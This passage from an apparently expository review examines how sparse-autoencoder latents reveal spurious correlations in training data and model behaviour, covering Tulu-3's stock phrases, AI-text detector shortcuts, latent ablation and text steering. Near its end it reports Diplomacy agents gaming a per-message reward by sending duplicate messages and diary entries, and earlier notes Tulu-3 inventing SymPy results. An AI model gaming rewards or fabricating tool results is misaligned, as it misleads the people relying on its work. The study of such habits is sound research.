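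| Why someone might call a pair spurious | Example | In new texts from the same source | In texts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Two unrelated rare latents fire in the same document | Disappears | Disappears |
| Faulty measurement | A "black holes" latent fires on the word "black" in comments about race | Recurs between latents, not concepts | Recurs where the same wording does |
| Common cause | Stack Exchange supplies both software texts and a question-and-answer format | Recurs | Recurs only where a similar cause operates |
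| A regularity that doesn't hold elsewhere | Machine-written texts in one dataset end in a full stop | Recurs | Disappears or reverses |

A pair can belong to more than one row, because a common cause explains why two things occur together, and the last row is about where they do. Bell and Wang illustrate the difference with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, which makes it useful for predicting the tides.

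Bell and Wang reviewed machine-learning research on spurious correlations and found that very few papers used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held on new data, resembled what a person would use, or could cause harm. One model trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because its position differed between hospitals. This correlation fails all four tests, but the remedy depends on which failure matters to the researcher. Someone worried about new data might add scans from more hospitals, while someone who wants the model to reason like a doctor would have to stop it from using the token at all.

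### Regularities that fail elsewhere

Kantamneni and colleagues found several correlations that were true of a dataset but probably not of much else. In one task, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a single latent achieved an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of texts, one of each kind, 82% of the time. The latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, the last token was more often a full stop in machine-written texts and more often a space in human ones.

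That difference may have come from how the texts were collected or cleaned. A detector that relied on it would fail once the spaces were removed. The latent's automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so an auditor who read only the label would not have found the cause. The researchers also found the shortcut without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier over millions of tokens from the Pile and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

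The document-level search would probably miss this shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at each latent's value on the last token, but the search takes the maximum over the whole text. Nearly every text has a full stop somewhere, so the latent would fire in nearly every text and the frequency limit would remove it.

In another task, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Numbers in headlines have no obvious connection to that presidency, and the correlation might well disappear in another newspaper's archive.

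Reading the labels and discarding latents that look irrelevant is a poor way to identify such shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by their relevance to detecting the phrase "living room", then tested them on sentences translated into French. The top-ranked latent, for living rooms, had been almost perfect in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The lowest-ranked latent, for scientific experiments, scored 0.65. Removing the lower-ranked latents helped on two of three such tasks, but the gain was small compared with the overall loss from changing the texts.

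In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that every detector they trained was nearly perfect at identifying machine-written academic peer reviews, so they suspected that the dataset had made the task artificially easy. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, appeared in 54,293 of the machine-written reviews but only 11 of the human ones. This could be a quirk of the prompts used to produce the reviews or how the model usually writes. Dugan and colleagues argue that if a formatting habit persists across contexts, there is a good case for using it to detect machine-written text.

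On a broader collection of texts, a detector built on latents from an ordinary language model relied heavily on signs of subject matter, such as HTML code and software licences. It held up better on unfamiliar data than a language model trained specifically for detection, even though these signs look like shortcuts. Its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on one test set, while the specialised model's fell from 0.998 to 0.86. Finding out whether a correlation holds elsewhere therefore requires testing it on texts from elsewhere, since how sensible it looks is not a reliable guide.

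### Whose question is it?

A person has to make the final decision about whether a correlation is relevant, because the same pair of features can be noise for one purpose and a discovery for another. A social scientist studying how people write about software would want to remove the effect of Stack Exchange, since it reflects which websites the Pile includes. An auditor of training data would want to know about that effect, because if most of the questions and answers in a training set are about software, the developers may want to add some on other subjects.

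The link between maths prompts and "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data is also an artefact of the data's source. Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. If all the responses generated under that instruction came from one part of the dataset, and nearly all of them contained the phrase, stratifying by part would have reduced the score to about zero and removed the search's best result.

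An auditor should score each pair of features both across the whole dataset and within each source. If only the overall score is high, the correlation comes from the mix of sources, and changing the mix could weaken it. If the score is also high within several unrelated sources, the correlation more likely comes from the subject or from how people write about it, and the auditor should expect it in new data too.

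A correlation can do harm even when a common cause explains it. Offensive comments in CivilComments may mention religion often because certain news stories attracted both religious arguments and insults. This would weaken any claim that commenters are hostile to religion in general, but a model trained on the comments would still be exposed to religion and insults together.

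## Has a model learned the correlation, and can an experiment show it?

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a correlation by changing a prompt, a training set or an activation and measuring how the model's output changes. The stock phrase in Tulu-3's training data is the best case to start with because two groups of researchers tested it in different ways.

### From the data to the model's answers

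Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the data that the research institute Ai2 used to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu-3, and found the phrase "I hope it is correct" in responses to maths prompts. They then compared parts of the dataset to see what else the prompts had in common, which gave them five candidate triggers, including whether a problem had several parts and whether it featured a character. They confirmed that the maths prompts whose responses contained the phrase had these features.

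Next, Jiang and colleagues gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied in the five features. Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used it. Problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase even when they were about coding, so the habit had spread partly beyond maths. Single-part questions without a character triggered it less. They conclude that the model had learned to link both lists and characters to the phrase.

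The new prompts were necessary because features occur together in training data. If nearly every multi-part maths problem also has a character, counting can't show which of the two the model responds to. An experimenter can write the missing combinations, such as a multi-part problem without a character. Five yes/no features give 32 combinations, and testing all of them would also show whether two features have an effect only in combination. Comparing prompts that have both features with prompts that have neither can't separate their effects. The coding prompts did separate subject from format, and they showed that the phrase doesn't require a maths question.

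The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes it unlikely that every chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B would end its answers this way. But it doesn't prove that the phrase came from Tulu-3's fine-tuning data. The base model could have picked it up from web text, and Meta's fine-tuning could have suppressed it. This is realistic because the wording isn't unique to Tulu-3. For example, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) includes a maths benchmark prompt that tells the model to end its solution with the same sentence. Almost any model given that prompt would produce the phrase, so a test for a learned habit has to leave such instructions out.

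Ai2's paper on the dataset includes the formatting instruction behind the phrase. This instruction is somewhat like an answer key, though Jiang and colleagues found it only after the search. It is unclear whether Ai2 wanted Tulu-3 to learn the phrase. If a dataset's creators published all the instructions they gave to the generating models, an auditor could list the habits those instructions should have produced and count how many the search missed. This would give a miss rate on natural data for correlations that come from such instructions.

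### Retraining without the phrase

The most direct way to test whether the model learned the habit from the data is to change the data and train again. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for the same phrase in *Chunky Post-Training*. They had found it by working in the opposite direction, from odd Tulu-3 responses back to the training data.

Their tracing tool, TURF, has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given an odd response, TURF finds the 1,000 training descriptions most similar to whatever is odd about it and counts which kinds of prompt those examples came from. For "I hope it is correct", the likely trigger was a maths problem in two parts, marked "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B". TURF's count ignores how common each kind of prompt is in the whole dataset, so a very common kind could rank first by chance. NPMI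 would correct for this, but the retraining is a much stronger check here.

Murray and colleagues found the pattern in over 100,000 of Tulu-3's roughly 940,000 training examples. Among the two-part prompts, 93% of responses contained the phrase. They trained models on varying numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it removed. Models trained on data without the phrase never produced it. This rules out pre-training as the source of the habit, which the comparison with Meta's chat model did not, because a habit inherited from pre-training would have survived.

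When the data mixed both versions, how often the model used the phrase depended on the mix. Developers could therefore keep the 100,000 useful maths problems and weaken such a habit by editing the responses or adding similar problems whose responses lack the phrase.

The experiment shows that the phrase in the data caused the phrase in the output. It is weaker evidence about why two-part problems became the trigger. To test that, researchers could move the phrase to a different kind of prompt, such as one-part geometry problems, and see whether those become the trigger instead.

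### Learned correlations that can do harm

The stock phrase is harmless, but Tulu-3 learned a similar link that lowers its accuracy. One of its maths datasets, numinamath, makes up 6.8% of the training examples. About 23% of numinamath's prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tulu-3 can't run Python, so when it writes SymPy code it may invent the result.

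Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to questions from another maths dataset without changing their meaning. Tulu-3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. This is a cleaner test than writing new prompts because each question serves as its own control. The result also shows that a model can learn a correlation that exists only because of how a dataset was put together. LaTeX and SymPy came largely from one source, and the model learned to use LaTeX itself as a cue for SymPy.

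A second experiment shows how few examples a model may need to learn a correlation. Tulu-3's data includes about 250 questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, with responses that correct the mistake. The model learned to reject true premises as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these corrections and of similar questions with true premises. Removing corrections or adding true examples made the models reject fewer true premises, while they still rejected over 90% of false ones.

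The search over a sample found the habit that filled a tenth of the dataset, but it would almost certainly have missed the one that made the model deny true facts. A random 10,000 of the 940,000 examples would contain only two or three of these 250 prompts, but more than 1,000 of the examples with "I hope it is correct". A frequency floor of 1% would also remove any latent that fired only on the invention questions. Searching all 940,000 examples would help only with a much lower floor.

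The invention habit also depended on more than those 250 prompts, which belong to a dataset of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users. When the researchers left out the rest of that dataset, the model rejected fewer true facts. Even a list of accurate pairs would not reveal this kind of interaction between groups of examples.

Later training can also change the strength of a learned habit. Ai2 released versions of Tulu-3 saved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, and after each of two later stages, which train on preferences and on verifiable rewards. Murray and colleagues tracked three other habits across these versions. Some grew and some shrank, without a clear pattern, but they generally didn't disappear. The retraining experiments stopped before the later stages, so they show what the example responses taught, but the finished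 model may use a habit more or less often than the retrained models do.

The model also rejected fewer true facts when the researchers put other exchanges before an invention question, even if those exchanges showed it rejecting facts. A test with bare prompts may therefore overstate how often a habit appears in long conversations. If a habit doesn't appear after a long system prompt, that is only weak evidence that the model never learned it.

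### A prediction about role-play

Outsiders can't retrain closed models, but they can use a correlation to predict behaviour on new prompts. Jiang and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. They collected each model's responses to general chat prompts and looked for latents in the prompts that were highly correlated with latents in the responses. They kept the pairs whose correlation grew from one model generation to the next.

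One of the top pairs linked "Roleplay scenarios" in the prompt to "personification of objects" in the response. To test this link, the researchers had GPT-4o write 185 new prompts that asked a model to play a character, and a judge decided whether each response personified an object. Newer models personified objects increasingly often, and GPT-5 almost always did.

Testing on new prompts was important because the selection could easily have produced a false trend. Five unrelated numbers have a 1 in 120 chance of being in increasing order, so among billions of possible pairs, many with no real trend would still meet the requirement for growth. The new prompts were not used in the selection, and 185 of them are enough to estimate each model's rate to within about 7 percentage points.

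Newer models personify objects more often in role-play, but this doesn't show that the link between role-play and personification, the original pair, has grown stronger. They may personify objects more in all their writing, which would raise the rate in role-play too. The experiment lacked a control set of ordinary creative-writing prompts. If personification rose much more in role-play than on those prompts, the link would have grown stronger.

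We also can't easily tell how typical this success is, because the researchers picked one pair from the top of the list. They could better estimate the method's reliability by choosing 20 pairs in advance, testing each on new prompts and reporting how many passed. The experiment doesn't explain why the behaviour grew, either. As with ChatGPT's goblins, finding the cause would require access to the training process.

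### Changing latents inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also change its latents directly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used correlations between latents to decide which ones to change in Gemma 2 2B. They worked with one prompt at a time, such as a question about the capital of China:

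1. At each layer, they kept every latent that was among the five strongest on any token of the prompt.
2. They connected two latents in adjacent layers if their values across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9.
3. They removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these tend to be too general.
4. They treated each group of latents that remained connected as a module.

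Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect on the output. The researchers measured this effect by setting a module's latents to zero, which is called ablation, and recording how the model's next-token probabilities changed. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they ablated the China module, the model's top answer was "Madrid", at 39%, followed by other European capitals. Ablation had apparently removed the information about the country without removing the request for a capital.

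The researchers then ablated one module while amplifying another, which means raising the activations of its latents. When they ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", an official language of Nigeria. They also swapped relations, for example replacing "capital" with "language". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

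| What the researchers exchanged | Country facts | Translations | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China for Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital for language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The averages for verbs combine very different results across tasks. Exchanging relations worked 81% of the time when the target was a verb's first letter and 31% when it was capitalisation. It never worked when the target was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense, although these tasks seem just as simple.

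Deng and colleagues selected modules by their effects as well as by correlation. For the country facts, they ablated candidate modules and kept those whose removal changed the answers in the most interpretable way. For the other tasks, they combined several modules that seemed relevant and had large effects. They then tested the modules on differently worded questions about the same countries and words. Labels would have been a poor guide, because none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some modules for translation languages had labels about programming.

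Two latents can also easily have a correlation above 0.9 within a prompt. If each fires on only one token of a 30-token prompt, and both fire on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Adjacent layers often contain such pairs because each layer passes most of its activation on to the next, so the same information can activate a latent in both layers.

This kind of correlation is very different from one found across documents. Deng and colleagues look for pairs that fire mostly on the same token, and the document search removes those pairs. A latent for maths in a prompt and a latent for hope at the end of the response would never form a module by their method, because they fire on different tokens.

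The interventions also don't measure which concepts appear in the same documents. Amplifying the Nigeria module changes an answer about China whether or not the two countries ever appear in the same text. Two concepts can also appear together in thousands of documents without either latent affecting the other. A causal effect between latents is evidence about how one model computes its output, so it can't replace a measurement of correlation in the texts, or vice versa.

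Editing the reader model's latents wouldn't explain Tulu-3's habit either, because Tulu-3 has its own activations. To study how those activations produce the habit, researchers would need an SAE that works on Tulu-3.

### Can correlations predict the effect of an edit?

Guo and colleagues proved that a latent's correlation with a behaviour generally doesn't determine what happens when someone edits the latent. A small example from their paper shows why.

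Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal in natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number is then perfectly correlated with the output. Someone relying on this correlation would predict that raising the first number by 1 raises the output by 1, but editing only the first number leaves the output unchanged. Natural text can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ there.

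The same problem arises with prompts when two features always occur together in the training data, which is why the Tulu-3 experiment needed new combinations. In a model with open weights, however, researchers can calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Guo and colleagues define the effect of a small edit, averaged over prompts, as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

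Here $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ is an output such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation. In the example, the gradient for the first number is zero, so the predicted effect of editing it is zero, which is correct. Calculating the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt.

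They compared this calculation with a linear fit, which predicts the effect of an edit from how a latent and the output vary together across prompts. They tested four models with one SAE each (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) on eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. For latents chosen by a statistical discovery method, the typical effect calculated from the gradient was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect the linear fit predicted.

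The researchers also switched off single latents and checked whether the answer became more or less probable. Where there was an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the linear fit in 17–35%. The fit used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for latents that fired earlier, and the researchers counted each prediction of zero as wrong. The low figures therefore don't mean that correlations usually point the wrong way. A fit that covered the whole prompt would avoid some of the errors, but in a follow-up analysis such fits still overstated the effects overall.

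For every model and task, switching off a set of latents chosen by their calculated effects also had a larger effect on held-out prompts than switching off a set chosen by correlation. But the calculation assumes a small edit. When the researchers raised a latent to five times its highest observed value, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

A pair's rank in a list of correlations gives an auditor little guidance on which latent to edit. This result concerns edits to activations, so it doesn't cast doubt on the correlations themselves or apply directly to retraining. The phrase "I hope it is correct" was a correlation in the data, and removing it from the data removed it from the output.

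### Changing one property of a text

Editing a prompt to change one property often changes others. Adding a character to a maths problem makes it longer. Rewriting a question in formal language may also make it sound more technical. If the model's response changes, the experimenter can't be sure which difference caused it.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose a way to handle this for properties that are hard to add by hand. They start with labelled texts, such as public comments from California council meetings rated for civility. They look for latents that differ between civil and uncivil comments, and a person picks the most relevant ones. They then have a language model write responses while they raise a chosen latent by different amounts, producing texts that differ mainly in that property. A researcher could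 show these texts to people, or use them as prompts for another model, and compare the reactions.

The researchers use correlation only to choose which latents to try. They then check whether each one does what its label implies by measuring how steadily the property grows as they raise the latent, and they have a judge rate whether the text remains coherent. In all three models they tested, latents from middle layers scored best on the two criteria combined.

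Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that steering a model in this way is "rarely surgical". Raising a latent for politeness might also make a text longer or more cautious. The usual remedy is to compare texts that are alike in every other respect, using an embedding of each text to measure similarity. But a good embedding also records how polite a text is. If the embedding separates polite from rude texts perfectly, no polite text has a comparable rude one, so the comparison can't be made.

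They remove from the embedding whatever the strength of the steered property can predict, then adjust for what is left. In simulations with real texts and artificial outcomes, where the true effects were known, this gave much more accurate estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. But if polite texts are always longer, removing what politeness predicts could also remove length, and the estimate might then attribute an effect of length to politeness. The simulations also can't show how well the method would work on the reactions of real readers.

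For Tulu-3, simpler edits are enough, since anyone can split a problem into two parts or add LaTeX. Steering would be more useful for a correlation involving a vague property such as a condescending tone. Even then, an auditor should measure the length, topic and difficulty of the edited prompts before attributing a change in the response to tone.

### Do the finds help anyone?

A discovered feature can be real and still be useless to the people who receive it. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports unusually thorough tests of this on agents that play Diplomacy. It looks for features that became more or less common over training, such as an agent adopting a Napoleonic persona, and compares three sources of hypotheses: single latents, groups of related latents, and a language model that summarised the games.

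In the first test, language-model judges saw two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first, both with and without being told a hypothesis. Being told the hypothesis significantly improved their guesses for 26 of 29 hypotheses based on groups of latents (90%), 9 of 20 based on single latents (45%) and 3 of 14 from the summaries (21%).

The test favoured the hypotheses, because the researchers chose one passage for containing the feature and took it from the stage of training that the hypothesis predicted. A judge who could recognise the feature would therefore guess correctly even if it had become only slightly more common. This choice may not have mattered much, since the average gain was similar, at about 7 to 8 percentage points, when both passages were chosen at random. The researchers also pooled the answers of three judges, which overstates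 the evidence if the judges tended to make the same errors.

Three experts also rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring. Hypotheses from the summaries averaged 0.90 out of 1, those from groups of latents 0.85, and those from single latents 0.63. Yet the summaries helped the judges least, possibly because they described long-term strategy, which is hard to see in 250 tokens.

In another study, 32 volunteers did the same early-or-late task for 18 hypotheses. Knowing that agents increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence improved accuracy by 52 percentage points, but knowing about their use of foreign languages reduced it by 28. Several of the passages for that second hypothesis contained no foreign language, so volunteers were looking for something that wasn't there. The figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain because each had only about 15 responses, but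 the results still give reason not to assume that an interesting feature will help the person who reads about it.

The researchers also tried using the features as advice. They added ten hypotheses to the system prompt of an agent that had not trained on the game, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, the 14.2% improvement mentioned earlier. They report a p-value of 0.006, which matches 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten games each, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05. The comparison agent received no advice, so the gain might also have come from having any strategic advice. A fairer control would give that agent ten general tips of similar length.

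One finding from the study could be tested with an experiment like the one on Tulu-3. In some phases of the game, the agents received a small reward for every message they sent, and they learned to send duplicates. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The latents for these two behaviours rose together over training, and a simple text search confirmed that the agents produced both kinds of duplicate. The researchers suggest that rewarding messages also led the agents to duplicate diary entries. They could test this by training again without the message reward and checking whether the duplicate diary entries disappear too.
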